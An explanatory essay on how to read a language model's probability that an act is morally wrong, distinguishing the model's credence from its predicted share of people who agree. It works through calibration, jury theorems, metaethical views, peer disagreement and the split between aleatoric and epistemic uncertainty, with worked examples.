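# Model confidence and population disagreement: two readings of a probability

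## What a 60 percent probability of wrongness can mean

A probability of moral wrongness is a number between 0 and 1 that a person or a computer model assigns to a statement such as "this act is wrong". Researchers collect these numbers from language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots, to learn which moral views the models express and how firmly. The number can be a credence, which is how sure the person or model is that the statement is true, or a prediction of what share of people would agree with it.

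On the Reddit forum r/AmItheAsshole, people describe a personal conflict and strangers comment on who is at fault. *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (Chen, Shin and colleagues, 2026) introduces the forum with the example of a poster who had not told a partner about being a millionaire. Suppose two language models read this story and both return 0.6. Model A is answering "How sure are you that keeping this secret was wrong?", while Model B is answering "What fraction of the forum's commenters would say that it was wrong?"

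Model A's 0.6 is its credence that the secrecy itself was wrong. If the secrecy was wrong, 0.6 was a better answer than 0.5 and a worse one than 0.9. Checking this requires a settled answer to the moral question, which is hard to get because, as Chen and colleagues point out, dilemmas of this kind do not generally have independently verifiable answers. A single settled answer would not be enough, because a credence of 0.6 allows for both outcomes. A checker would need many acts that Model A rated at 0.6, with a settled verdict on each.

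Model B's 60 percent is an estimate of the share of commenters who would call the secrecy wrong. A survey about this single act can check the estimate, provided that many people answer. Nobody has to settle whether the secrecy is actually wrong, and the estimate could be exactly right even if the majority is mistaken.

### Notation

Let W be the claim "the act is wrong", and let c be a model's credence in W. The population share, s, is the fraction of a stated group of people who would judge the act wrong, and the predicted share, ŝ, is a model's estimate of s. Model A gives c = 0.6 and Model B gives ŝ = 0.6. We don't yet know Model A's predicted share or Model B's credence.

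A model will rarely know s exactly. It might think that 0.5 and 0.7 are equally likely values. Now pick one person at random from the group. If s is 0.5, the chance that this person says "wrong" is 0.5, and if s is 0.7, the chance is 0.7. Weighting each case by its probability gives 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.6. In general:

P(a randomly chosen person says "wrong") = the sum, over possible values x, of P(s = x) × x = E[s]

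E[s] is the expected value of s, the average of its possible values weighted by the probability the model assigns to each. It is also the natural single number to give as ŝ. The calculation does not use the credence c.

Bringing c in requires an assumption about how people's answers depend on whether the act is wrong. Let a be the chance that a random person says "wrong" if W is true, and b the chance if W is false. Then:

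P(a randomly chosen person says "wrong") = a × c + b × (1 − c)

This equals c for every value of c only when a = 1 and b = 0, which means everybody in the group always gets the moral question right. If people sometimes get it wrong, the two numbers can be far apart. For example, if a model's estimates of a and b are 0.61 and 0.41, and its credence in W is 0.95, its probability that a random person says "wrong" should be 0.60.

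### Sure or unsure, agreed or divided

A model's confidence in its judgment of an act can be high or low, and people can agree or disagree about the act, which makes four combinations. The numbers below are invented for illustration.

| | People mostly agree | People divide |
|---|---|---|
| **Model sure** | Stealing a blind man's wallet: c = 0.99, ŝ = 0.99 | Hiding one's wealth from a partner: c = 0.95, ŝ = 0.60 |
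| **Model unsure** | Badly harming animals of doubtful moral standing for a tiny human benefit: c = 0.49, ŝ = 0.05 | Refusing to take in a relative's child: c = 0.50, ŝ = 0.50 |

A model can consistently assign a 95 percent probability to the secrecy being wrong while predicting that only 60 percent of people would say so. It may give great weight to honesty between partners and also account for the many commenters who regard a bank balance as private.

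A similar pattern appears in content moderation. In *Two Uncertainties Are Not One*, Yadav (2026) tested a commercial model that answers yes/no questions with probabilities, using 142,658 online comments, each with the fraction of human raters who had called it toxic. The model gave a 0.96 probability of being toxic both to a sarcastic comment that 30 percent of raters had flagged and to another comment that 60 percent had flagged. If 0.96 is read as a prediction of the share of raters who would flag the comment, it is far too high in both cases. If it is read as the model's confidence that the comment is toxic, it may or may not be too high, and the raters' split cannot settle that without some view about how reliable the raters are. Yadav makes the corresponding point about the human figure, writing that a share near one half represents "a contested value split, not a 50% chance of an objectively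 wrong action". Over the whole set, the model's uncertainty had almost no correlation with the raters' disagreement (−0.04). The set deliberately over-represents contested comments, so that figure may not hold for ordinary traffic.

The animal example adapts a case in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*. An agent has 49 percent credence that the members of some species have moral standing, and can do something that helps a human very slightly but harms those animals massively. According to the entry, it seems reckless to disregard a 49 percent chance of doing something deeply wrong. If the act is wrong if and only if the animals have moral standing, c is also 0.49. Now suppose the predicted share of people who would object is only 0.05. Someone who mistook that share for the probability that the act is wrong would see little reason to hesitate.

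People can disagree about an act without being unsure about it. Chen and colleagues studied 135 forum posts, measuring both the split between verdicts and the proportion of comments on each side that sounded certain. Where the split was close to even, the more certain side was sometimes the larger and sometimes the smaller. A 60–40 split can therefore consist entirely of people who have no doubts, so s does not measure how confident the members of the group are.

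Learning the split does change some people's confidence. In the same study, participants judged a dilemma, saw how many forum users agreed with them, and then judged it again. In 15.9 percent of cases they switched verdict or became less confident, compared with 5.3 percent in a control group that wasn't shown other people's views. The study could not show that the revised judgments were better, and the paper warns against treating popularity as evidence that a view is morally correct.

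### Whose answers, and to which question

A population share is undefined until someone specifies the population and the wording of the question. Chen and colleagues' figures describe people who chose to leave a verdict under a post on an English-language Reddit forum between 2013 and April 2020. A few of the study's participants objected that Reddit is an unrepresentative source of opinion. Asking the partner's friends, or a random sample of adults in Jakarta, could give a different s for the same act.

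The choice of answer options matters too. Commenters on the forum use four main verdicts: the poster is at fault, everyone is at fault, the poster is not at fault, or no one is. Chen and colleagues merged the first two into "at fault" and the other two into "not at fault", and left out comments that only asked for more information. Suppose the four verdicts drew 45, 15, 30 and 10 percent. Then 60 percent of commenters find the poster at fault, but only 45 percent blame the poster alone. Neither figure is quite the share who would say "wrong", since a person can find someone at fault for clumsiness without thinking they did anything morally wrong.

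The credence c also needs a clear claim, because "wrong" might mean wrong all things considered or merely inconsiderate. Unlike s, it does not need a specified population. Surveying people in Jakarta instead of Reddit users would change what s refers to, but the claim W would stay the same.

### Annotators, majority labels and calibration

Annotators are the people who supply the answers for a language model's test set. When several annotators answer the same item, the shares giving each answer make up the human distribution for that item, such as 60 percent "wrong" and 40 percent "not wrong". Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022), in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*, treat each annotator's answer as an independent draw from a fixed set of probabilities. On that assumption, the probability that an annotator answers "wrong" is the share of the population that would answer "wrong",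 and the observed frequency of that answer estimates this share.

The estimate can be rough when there are few annotators. With five, it can only move in steps of 20 percentage points. The forum posts in the study by Chen and colleagues have about 400 verdicts each on average, and the sentence pairs that Baan and colleagues used have 100 new answers each about how the two sentences are logically related, but few datasets have that many answers per item.

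Many test sets keep only the majority label, the answer most annotators gave, and treat it as the single correct answer, or gold label. This discards the size of the majority, so a 51–49 split looks the same as a unanimous vote. The majority label also depends on which annotators answered. If s is 0.6 and five people drawn at random label the act, there is a 32 percent chance that most of them will say "not wrong".

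Predictions are calibrated if, among cases given probability p, the event happens in a fraction p of them. If a calibrated weather forecaster says "70 percent" on a hundred days, it will rain on about seventy. For moral judgments, someone has to decide what the event is. It could be that the act is wrong, or that a randomly chosen person says so. Baan and colleagues observe that researchers commonly check a prediction against the majority answer, which makes the event "most annotators say 'wrong'" and gives 0.6 a third meaning. If s is known to be 0.6 and a thousand people answer, a random person says "wrong" with probability 0.6, but the majority is almost certain to say "wrong".

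Some training methods combine the two readings in a single number. In *Aligning LLM Uncertainty with Human Disagreement in Subjectivity Analysis* (2026), a model has to predict the majority label and give a confidence between 0.5 and 1 that is meant to reflect how much the annotators disagreed. A user who sees "wrong, confidence 0.6" from such a model could easily read it as doubt about the label, when the training target was a split among annotators. The probability that a model will generate an answer is a third quantity, which *Express Your Doubts* (2025) distinguishes from the probability that the answer is correct.

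### Belief and frequency

The ambiguity is much older than language models. In 1945 the philosopher Rudolf Carnap distinguished two concepts of probability. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic*, probability1 is epistemic, the degree to which evidence confirms a hypothesis, while probability2 is long-run relative frequency, such as the frequency of lung cancer among German men under 30. Carnap thought the dispute between the two schools was futile because each had a different concept in mind. In 1980 David Lewis agreed that there were two concepts but thought Carnap had picked slightly the wrong pair. He replaced degree of confirmation with credence, and long-run frequency with chance.

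In these terms, c is a credence and s is a frequency, though in a particular group of people rather than an endless series of trials. The predicted share ŝ involves both, because it is a belief about a frequency. Carnap allowed for this when he described probability1 as an estimate of probability2. Models A and B therefore both express a degree of belief, or an estimate based on one, but about different things. Machine learning makes a related distinction between aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from chance, and epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) cautions that a model's predictions need not match the process that generates the data.

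The mathematics of probability does not distinguish the two readings. Andrei Kolmogorov's axioms of 1933 require that probabilities are never negative, that the full set of possibilities has probability 1, and that the probability of one or another of several mutually exclusive possibilities is the sum of their probabilities. Coherent credences and shares of a population both obey these rules. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) notes that suitably scaled lengths and masses do too. If a model's outputs for "wrong" and "not wrong" add up to 1, they could therefore be either credences or population shares.

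Ian Hacking's *The Emergence of Probability* (1975) examines why people keep conflating the two meanings. According to Daston's account of the book in *The History of Emergences* (2007), Hacking's answer is that the modern concept had both meanings from the start. Around 1660, an older sense of "probable", meaning an opinion backed by respected authorities, merged with a new idea that things themselves can provide evidence. Critics have replied that this idea already existed in ancient writing on rhetoric and divination.

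Daston uses the forecast "there is a 70 percent chance of rain tomorrow" to show how persistent the confusion is. It might mean that the meteorologists are 70 percent certain of rain, that rain fell on 70 percent of similar days in the past, that it will rain for 70 percent of the period, or that 70 percent of well-informed meteorologists believe it will rain. The similar-days reading is closest to the official one, but all four have had defenders, including meteorologists. If each meteorologist is 70 percent certain of rain, and believing it will rain means thinking it more likely than not, then 100 percent of them believe it will rain.

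## How a split in moral opinion bears on whether an act is wrong

The population share s and the credence c are different quantities, but s can still be evidence about whether an act is wrong. If people are at all good at telling right from wrong, the fact that 60 percent of them condemn an act is some reason to think it wrong. The share alone does not determine c, because the strength of this evidence also depends on how many people answered, how reliable they are and whether they formed their opinions independently.

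### From votes to a credence

Bayes' theorem is the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence. It is easiest to apply to odds, which here means the probability that the act is wrong divided by the probability that it is not:

new odds = old odds × P(these votes, if the act is wrong) / P(these votes, if it is not)

Suppose c starts at 0.5, so the odds are 1. Ten people then judge the act. Each has a 55 percent chance of being right, whether or not the act is wrong. Their judgments are also independent, meaning that if we already knew whether the act was wrong, one person's answer wouldn't help us predict another's.

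A vote for "wrong" is then 0.55/0.45 ≈ 1.22 times as likely if the act is wrong as if it is not. Each vote for "wrong" multiplies the odds that the act is wrong by 1.22, and each vote for "not wrong" divides them by 1.22. If the ten people split 6 to 4, four votes on each side cancel and two are left over, so the new odds are (0.55/0.45)² ≈ 1.49 and c is about 0.60. If a hundred people split 60 to 40, twenty votes are left over, so the odds are (0.55/0.45)²⁰ ≈ 55 and c is about 0.98.

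The share is 60 percent both times, so it is a coincidence that the smaller group's credence matches it. List (2004), in *On the Significance of the Absolute Margin*, gives the general formula. Let r be the credence before the vote, p each person's chance of being right, and m the margin, which is the number of votes for "wrong" minus the number against. Then:

c = r × pᵐ / (r × pᵐ + (1 − r) × (1 − p)ᵐ)

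In List's jury model, the credence that the majority is right depends on the margin of votes, not the proportion. A vote of 507 to 493 is therefore slightly better evidence than a vote of 12 to 0, because its margin is 14 instead of 12. If each juror has a 0.55 chance of being right and the prior is even, the credence is 0.94 for the close vote and 0.92 for the unanimous one.

### Changing the assumptions

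The table applies the same method to both splits under different assumptions. Unless otherwise noted in a row, c starts at 0.5 and the judges are independent and right 55 percent of the time.

| Assumption | Credence after 6 to 4 | Credence after 60 to 40 |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 0.60 | 0.98 |
| c starts at 0.1 | 0.14 | 0.86 |
| Judges are right 50 percent of the time | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Judges are right 45 percent of the time | 0.40 | 0.02 |
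| Judges come in pairs, and one copies the other | 0.55 | 0.88 |
| Judges say "wrong" 80 percent of the time if the act is wrong, 40 percent if it is not | 0.44 | 0.09 |

If judges are no more accurate than a coin toss, their opinions don't change the credence that the act is wrong, however many judges there are. If they are less accurate than that, a majority for "wrong" is evidence that the act is permissible. People might be this unreliable about a practice that everyone around them grew up with and never questioned.

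When people copy each other's moral opinions, fewer of those opinions count as separate evidence. Suppose a hundred people belong to ten groups of ten, and each group repeats its leader's opinion. A 60 to 40 split then contains only ten separate judgments, so it supports a credence of 0.60, the same as a 6 to 4 split among ten people who judge independently.

The last row describes people who are quick to condemn. They are right more often than not whether or not the act is wrong, but a 60 percent majority for "wrong" still lowers the credence that it is. If the act is wrong, about 80 of the hundred should say so, and if it is not, about 40 should. A count of 60 is 20 away from each figure, but chance variation is wider around 40 than around 80, so 60 fits "not wrong" better. List shows that when people's reliability depends on whether the act is wrong, the margin alone no longer determines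 the credence.

In practice nobody knows p exactly. Romeijn and Atkinson, in *A Condorcet Jury Theorem for Unknown Juror Competence*, use the votes to learn about it, and find that the credence then depends on the size of the jury as well as the margin. For example, if every value of p from 0.5 to 1 is equally likely before the vote, a 12 to 0 vote gives a credence above 0.999, while 507 to 493 gives only about 0.67. This reverses List's ranking, because unanimity suggests that the jurors are very reliable, while a near-tie suggests that they are close to guessing.

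Large surveys can also produce results that would be almost impossible if the formula's assumptions were true. If a million people judged independently and each had a 55 percent chance of being right, almost exactly 55 percent or 45 percent of them would say "wrong". A result of 60 percent would be about a hundred standard deviations from 55 percent. The formula would still give a credence of almost 1 that the act is wrong, but the sensible conclusion would be that its assumptions are false.

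### Condorcet's jury theorem

The best-known result about groups of this kind is the jury theorem, published in 1785 by the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher. It concerns a choice between two answers, one of which is correct. If voters are independent and each has the same chance above one half of being right, then the majority's chance of being right rises toward 1 as the group grows. If each voter is right 55 percent of the time, the majority is right about 63 percent of the time in a group of 11, about 84 percent in a group of 101, and more than 99.9 percent in a group of 1,001.

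These figures give the chance, before anyone votes, that the majority will be right. If the split is already known, a model should use the probability that the act is wrong given those votes, which List's formula gives. Both calculations depend on the same two conditions.

The independence condition is hard to satisfy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) points out that a secret ballot does not ensure independence, because voters who never influence one another can still share evidence, concepts and ways of thinking. A shared influence that misleads one voter will probably mislead others too. Members of one moral tradition may give the same answer without copying one another.

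One remedy is to consider only cases with the same shared influences, so that those influences can no longer make votes correlated. But some of those cases will be misleading, and in them the average voter will be wrong more often than right. The conditions of independence and reliability are therefore hard to satisfy together. A weaker theorem, which Franz Dietrich and Kai Spiekermann published in 2013, allows for misleading cases as long as reliability tends to be above one half. Larger groups still do better, but the chance that the majority is right levels off below 1. If shared influences point towards the truth in 80 percent of cases and away from it in the rest, even a vast majority will be right only about 80 percent of the time.

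Discussion gives voters more common influences, but it can also make each voter more reliable by exposing them to evidence and arguments they had missed. According to the encyclopedia's entry, discussion usually helps, though groups can also spread misleading evidence or follow bad opinion leaders.

Estimating p is also difficult for moral questions. A weather forecaster's record shows how often the forecasts came true, but checking a person's record of moral judgments requires a list of acts already known to be wrong, and people who disagree about morality may disagree about that list.

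### What a moral credence is about

The jury theorem assumes that one of the two answers is correct. Philosophers disagree about what, if anything, makes a moral answer correct, and c means something different on each view.

Moral realists hold that whether an act is wrong does not depend on what anyone thinks of it. On this view, c is a credence about a fact that people can get wrong, and s could be 1 even though the act is permissible. Votes are evidence about that fact, as medical tests are evidence about a disease.

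Jury theorems do not require realism, however. According to the encyclopedia's entry, the correct answer could be a socially constructed fact, provided that it exists before the vote and does not depend on who votes or how the votes are counted.

That proviso matters if "wrong" means "judged wrong by most people in the group". On this definition, c is the probability that s is greater than one half. A model that is certain that s is 0.6 should be certain that the act is wrong, so c is 1. If the model instead thinks that s is equally likely to be 0.5 or 0.7, its predicted share ŝ is still 0.6, but c is 0.5, because exactly half is not most. The jury theorem is not useful here, because a vote of the whole group would determine whether the act is wrong rather than provide evidence about it. A poll of part of the group is still evidence about the rest. If every value of s was equally likely before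 the poll, and six of ten randomly chosen people say "wrong", c is about 0.73.

Relativists hold that moral claims are true or false only relative to a standard, such as a society's moral code. On this view, a credence of 0.6 that an act is wrong is incomplete until someone names the standard. Even then, the majority's opinion may not settle whether the act is wrong, because most members of a society can misapply their own code. They might accept a rule against deceiving a partner but fail to notice that hiding one's wealth from a partner breaks it.

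### Degrees of moral certainty for expressivists

Expressivists take moral judgments to express attitudes such as disapproval, instead of beliefs about moral facts. This makes it hard to say what a credence of 0.6 in "this act is wrong" would be. *Metaethical Implications* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) sets out the problem, which Michael Smith made prominent in 2002. Moral judgments vary both in how sure a person is and in how serious they think the wrong is. Someone can be almost certain that dodging a small tax is a minor wrong, and only half sure that eating factory-farmed chicken is a serious one. But attitudes such as disapproval vary most obviously in strength. If strength represents how serious the person thinks the wrong is, nothing is left to represent how sure they are.

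How stable a person's attitude is cannot tell us how sure they are. MacAskill and colleagues describe someone who swings from one strong moral opinion to another depending on the newspaper they read. This person is very sure of each opinion, even though it doesn't last.

James Lenman proposed that wondering whether an act is wrong means wondering whether a better-informed and cleverer version of oneself would disapprove of it. A person's degree of certainty that the act is wrong is then an ordinary credence about what that improved self would think. The objection is that a person could be certain the improved self would disapprove and still doubt that this disapproval shows the act is wrong.

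Michael Ridge tried to capture this remaining doubt by adding a second component, the strength of the person's desire to follow such an advisor relative to their other desires. Krister Bykvist and Jonas Olson replied in 2009 that falling in love would then make people less sure of their moral views, because it strengthens their other desires. Measuring the desire's absolute strength instead would imply that depression destroys moral certainty.

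Sepielli (2012) argues in *Normative uncertainty for non-cognitivists* that some versions of non-cognitivism can meet Smith's challenge. His account uses an attitude called "being for". Being sure that an act is wrong means being strongly for blaming people for it, and the seriousness of the wrong is the amount of blame, so certainty and seriousness can vary separately. MacAskill and colleagues object that a utilitarian, who judges acts by their effect on overall happiness, could be certain that murder is wrong and yet oppose blaming murderers because blame does no good.

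Ridge later changed his approach and argued that expressivists can say exactly what their opponents say about credence. Many theories tie a credence to the bets a person would accept, and on Ridge's account that works for moral claims too. Bykvist, Björkholm and Olson (2020), in *Quasi-realism and normative certitude*, argue that this account faces severe difficulties of its own. The dispute remains open. MacAskill and colleagues conclude that expressivists have not yet found a plausible account, but Bykvist, a leading critic of the proposals, co-wrote that chapter.

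None of these proposals makes c a count of other people's opinions. On Lenman's proposal, for instance, a survey would be relevant to c only if other people's reactions indicated what one's improved self would think.

### Whether disagreement should lower confidence

The calculations so far have included the reliability of the judges who vote. Philosophers have also asked what someone who already holds a view should do on learning that epistemic peers, people who are equally capable and have the same evidence, disagree.

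Elga (2006), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, defends the equal weight view, on which a peer's conclusion should count for as much as one's own. David Christensen is sympathetic to a similar policy of splitting the difference. Kelly (2011), in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, rejects the equal weight view but gives an example that makes it attractive. Two people have thermometers that have been equally accurate in the past, but one now shows 68 degrees and the other 72. It would be unreasonable for either person to favor a reading merely because it came from their own thermometer.

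Elga's main argument is that favouring your own conclusions over a peer's leads to an absurd result. Suppose you regard a friend as a peer, but whenever the two of you disagree you think it 70 percent likely that you are right. After a hundred disagreements, you would expect to have been right in about 70 and your friend in about 30. You could then conclude that you are the better judge without having checked a single answer.

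The equal weight view has uncomfortable results too. Thoughtful people disagree about most controversial moral questions, so the view seems to require suspending judgment on nearly all of them. And someone with 99 peers would have to give their own careful thinking only a hundredth of the weight, which makes forming a moral view look like conducting a poll. Elga denies that his view requires giving up all controversial opinions, and he mentions that one way to avoid that result is to count fewer of one's associates as peers.

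Kelly's central objection to the equal weight view is that it takes no account of how well each person assessed the evidence. Suppose the arguments strongly favour the view that an act is permissible. One person assesses them correctly and has a credence of 0.1 that the act is wrong, while a peer misreads them and has a credence of 0.9. Under equal weight, both should move to 0.5, regardless of what the arguments support. On Kelly's total evidence view, both should consider the original evidence as well as the fact that a peer disagrees, so the person who assessed the arguments correctly may be entitled to move less.

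*A Defense of the (Almost) Equal Weight View* calls Kelly's challenge ingenious but maintains that equal weight, or something close to it, must be correct. Weatherson (2013) raises another problem for the view in *Disagreements, Philosophical and Otherwise*. Some philosophers reject the equal weight view, so its supporters seem obliged to become less confident in it.

Both sides accept that a peer's opinion can matter. Elga's argument is hard to reject when people know only that they disagree, as with the thermometers. Kelly's is more convincing when people can re-examine the reasons, as they usually can with a moral question.

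Even on the equal weight view, s need not equal c. On that view, a person with a credence of 0.5 and a peer with a credence of 0.1 should both move to 0.3. We can extend this to a hundred peers by taking a simple average. Suppose that 60 of them think the act is wrong, each with a credence of 0.51, and the other 40 are nearly certain that it is not, each with a credence of 0.01. The share who say "wrong" is 60 percent, but the average credence is 0.31. The average is guaranteed to equal the share only if everyone is completely certain of their answer.

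### What each number can be scored against

Researchers can score a predicted share with a survey alone, but to score a moral credence they must first state what counts as the correct answer. Suppose a model gives c = 0.6 for the secretive millionaire, and 60 percent of a large random sample of the stated group say "wrong". If "wrong" means "judged wrong by most of this group", the survey settles the answer, and a credence of 1 would have scored best. If it means "contrary to the group's moral code", researchers need an account of the code and of how it applies to the secret. On a realist view, the survey doesn't settle the answer, and how it should affect c depends on assumptions about reliability and independence like those in the table. Researchers could get a workable standard by testing only acts that almost everyone agrees are wrong, such as torturing someone for fun, but good scores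 on those acts would be weak evidence about the quality of the model's credences on contested ones.

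## Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty about people's judgements

A survey can check a predicted share of 0.6, but the number alone does not show how certain the prediction is. One model, trained on polls about very similar acts, might assign a high probability to a 60–40 split in opinion. Another might assign a probability of 0.6 to everybody saying yes and 0.4 to everybody saying no. Machine-learning researchers describe this difference with the terms aleatoric and epistemic. More knowledge could remove epistemic uncertainty, but aleatoric uncertainty would remain even with full knowledge of the process producing the outcomes.

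### The sorting depends on the question

Suppose a model is given a poll of every commenter on r/AmItheAsshole, and exactly 60 percent think the secretive millionaire did wrong. The model is still uncertain about what a randomly chosen commenter will say. This uncertainty is aleatoric, because more polling would not reduce it. Any uncertainty the model had before the poll about the share of commenters who would say "wrong" was epistemic, and the poll removed it.

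"Was the secrecy wrong?" is a different question from both. Picking another commenter may change the answer the model receives but not whether the secrecy was wrong, so the split among commenters is not chance variation in the wrongness of the act. If there is a fact about whether the act is wrong, doubt about it is epistemic, even if nobody knows how to remove that doubt.

Extra information can move uncertainty from one category to the other. Suppose the randomly chosen commenter has condemned every secretive partner on the forum for years. Her answer is now easy to predict, although a random commenter's is as hard as before. Similarly, if the post does not mention whether the couple share their bills, commenters may divide because they imagine different arrangements, and the split could shrink once the poster explains. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, raise this problem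 for chatbots, which can ask a user follow-up questions. They cite Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen, who argued in a 2009 paper about engineering that the choice of label is ultimately the modeller's. On that view, modellers use the labels to tell other people which uncertainties they intend to reduce.

*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) distinguishes disagreement caused by different beliefs about the right answer from disagreement caused by inconsistency in how people express those beliefs. A commenter who thinks the secrecy was wrong might misread the options or answer differently on another day, so one answer per person is not enough to tell the two apart. Lail (2026), in *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels*, counts both kinds of disagreement as aleatoric because neither shrinks when more people answer.

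### Dividing up a prediction of 0.6

The most common way to put numbers on the two kinds uses entropy, a measure of how unpredictable an outcome is. For a question with two possible answers, one of which has probability p, the entropy in bits is:

H(p) = −p × log₂ p − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)

It is 0 when the answer is certain and 1 when the two answers are equally likely. At p = 0.6 it is 0.971.

Now suppose the model has a second-order distribution, which is a probability distribution over the possible values of the population share s. Its predicted share ŝ is the mean of that distribution. The entropy of one person's answer then splits into two parts:

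H(ŝ) = E[H(s)] + remainder

E[H(s)] is the average entropy of an answer over the possible values of s, weighted by the model's probabilities. This is the aleatoric part, because it is the uncertainty that would remain, on average, after learning s. The remainder is the epistemic part, which is the average amount by which learning s would reduce the entropy of one person's answer.

Three hypothetical models, D, U and M, all predict 0.6. Model D assigns all its probability to s = 0.6, which means a divided group. Model U assigns 60 percent probability to everyone saying "wrong" and 40 percent to nobody saying it, so the group is unanimous either way. Model M is between the two and assigns equal probability to s = 0.5 and s = 0.7.

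| | Possible values of s | Total entropy | Aleatoric part | Epistemic part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Model D** | 0.6 | 0.971 | 0.971 | 0 |
| **Model M** | 0.5 or 0.7 | 0.971 | 0.941 | 0.030 |
| **Model U** | 1 or 0 | 0.971 | 0 | 0.971 |

These differences matter when deciding whether to run a survey. One person's answer would resolve all of Model U's uncertainty about the group, but even a thousand answers would give Model D no new information.

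Variance splits in the same way. The variance of a single yes-or-no answer is ŝ × (1 − ŝ), which is 0.24 here. It is the sum of an aleatoric part, the average of s × (1 − s), and an epistemic part, the variance of s. The 0.24 is all aleatoric for Model D, all epistemic for Model U, and 0.23 aleatoric and 0.01 epistemic for Model M.

### Disputes over the definitions

Researchers disagree about whether Model U has a lot of epistemic uncertainty. Kirchhof and colleagues discuss a very similar case, in which a learner has ruled out every probability except 0 and 1. If epistemic uncertainty is how much the remaining candidates disagree, as in the entropy formula, this learner has the maximum. Other researchers hold that epistemic uncertainty should shrink as candidates are ruled out. By that standard, this learner has almost none because only two candidates remain, and a learner that found every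 value of s equally likely would have the most. The entropy formula gives the latter learner only 0.28 bits of epistemic uncertainty. A third group measures epistemic uncertainty by how far a case lies from the training examples, so their answer depends on how many similar cases the learner has seen.

The meaning of "aleatoric" is disputed too. A model that counts the words in a post but ignores their order cannot distinguish "Tom lied to Ann" from "Ann lied to Tom", however much data it has. Kirchhof and colleagues report that some researchers would call the resulting uncertainty aleatoric, because this type of model cannot reduce it, while others would not, because a better type of model could.

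*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* argues that researchers use "aleatoric" and "epistemic" for too many different quantities. "Aleatoric" can refer to the variation in the training data, the variation in the test data, the uncertainty a model would have after unlimited further data, or the average entropy E[H(s)] it computes now. These need not be equal. For example, verdicts might split 60–40 in the Reddit data used to train a model and 90–10 in the survey of Jakarta adults used to test it. The average entropy is also only an estimate of the uncertainty that would remain after unlimited data, and the estimate can be poor even in very simple models.

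*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* proposes starting from a decision and the loss from getting it wrong, and defining uncertainty as the loss the decision-maker expects from the best available choice. The reducible part is how much that loss is expected to fall with more data, which depends on the loss function, the learning method and the data still to come. Neither variance nor entropy is the right measure for every purpose, because variance follows from squared error and entropy from logarithmic loss.

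Estimates of the two kinds of uncertainty also overlap in practice. Kirchhof and colleagues cite a benchmark by Mucsányi and colleagues in which the aleatoric and epistemic estimates had rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999 across a wide range of methods. *Interpretable Uncertainty Routing Separating Emotion Ambiguity from Distribution Shift* (2026) compared both estimates with how much annotators disagreed about the emotion shown in photographs of faces. The aleatoric estimate had a correlation of 0.657 with disagreement, and the epistemic estimate, which is not supposed to track disagreement, had a correlation of 0.586.

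For people's answers to a single moral question, researchers can avoid much of this by defining epistemic uncertainty narrowly, as the variance of the model's second-order distribution over s. They can then check whether the model's predicted shares differ from the true shares by as much as that variance implies.

### Why one answer per act is not enough

Suppose a researcher takes 1,000 acts for which the predicted share is 0.6 and asks one person about each. If opinion on every act is split 60 to 40, as Model D predicts, about 600 people will say "wrong". If everybody condemns 600 of the acts and nobody condemns the other 400, as Model U allows, about 600 people will still say "wrong". One answer per act cannot distinguish these two cases, however many acts the researcher adds.

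Two people's answers about each act can separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. If a share s of people would call an act wrong, the chance that two people chosen independently both say "wrong" is s². A model that is unsure of s should therefore predict the average of s².

| | Both say "wrong" | They differ | Both say "not wrong" |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Model D** | 0.36 | 0.48 | 0.16 |
| **Model M** | 0.37 | 0.46 | 0.17 |
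| **Model U** | 0.60 | 0 | 0.40 |

Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues (2024) explain the same point with X-rays in *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration*. A model gives a 50 percent probability that a bone needs a cast. The scans that get this prediction might all be ambiguous, or half might clearly need a cast and half clearly not, with the model unable to tell them apart. If one doctor reads each scan, half the opinions will be "cast" in either case. If a second doctor reads each scan independently, the two doctors will disagree on half of the ambiguous scans and on none of the clear ones.

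The table also shows that small amounts of epistemic uncertainty are hard to detect. Models D and M differ by only one percentage point in the probability they assign to both people saying "wrong", so a researcher would need thousands of acts to tell which model was closer to the truth.

### Predicting pairs of answers

Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024), in *Experts Don't Cheat*, turned this idea into a training method. Applied to moral judgments, it would work as follows:

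1. For each act in the training set, collect answers from two people chosen independently.
2. Train a model to predict both answers, giving it the first answer before it predicts the second.
3. For a new act, record the model's probability that the first person says "wrong". This is ŝ.
4. Tell the model that the first person did say "wrong", and record its probability that the second person will say so too. Call this ŝ₊.
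5. Calculate V = ŝ × (ŝ₊ − ŝ).

The procedure doesn't require surveying anyone about the new act, because the "answer" in step 4 is hypothetical. Johnson and colleagues compare the procedure to letting a student peek at someone else's work. A student who already knows the material gains nothing by peeking, so a large change in the prediction is a sign of ignorance.

Model D assigns probability 1 to 60 percent of people saying "wrong", so one person's answer leaves ŝ₊ at 0.6, and V = 0.6 × (0.6 − 0.6) = 0. Model U assigns probability 1 to everyone giving the same answer, so one "wrong" raises ŝ₊ to 1, and V = 0.6 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.24. For Model M, one "wrong" makes 0.7 a little more likely than 0.5, which raises ŝ₊ to about 0.617 and gives a V of 0.01.

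These are exactly the variances of s calculated earlier. Multiplying ŝ by ŝ₊ gives the probability that both people say "wrong", which is the average of s². Subtracting ŝ² leaves the variance of s.

The accuracy of V depends on how well the model predicts pairs of answers. Johnson and colleagues prove that if those predictions are calibrated, so that pairs occur as often as the model predicts, then V equals the average squared gap between the predicted share and the true share. They call this property second-order calibration. It also limits how often large errors can occur. Among acts with a V of 0.0005, for example, at least 95 percent must have a true share within 0.10 of the prediction. The limit is looser for larger values of V. For Model M's V of 0.01, the same formula guarantees only that at least 95 percent of acts fall within about 0.45.

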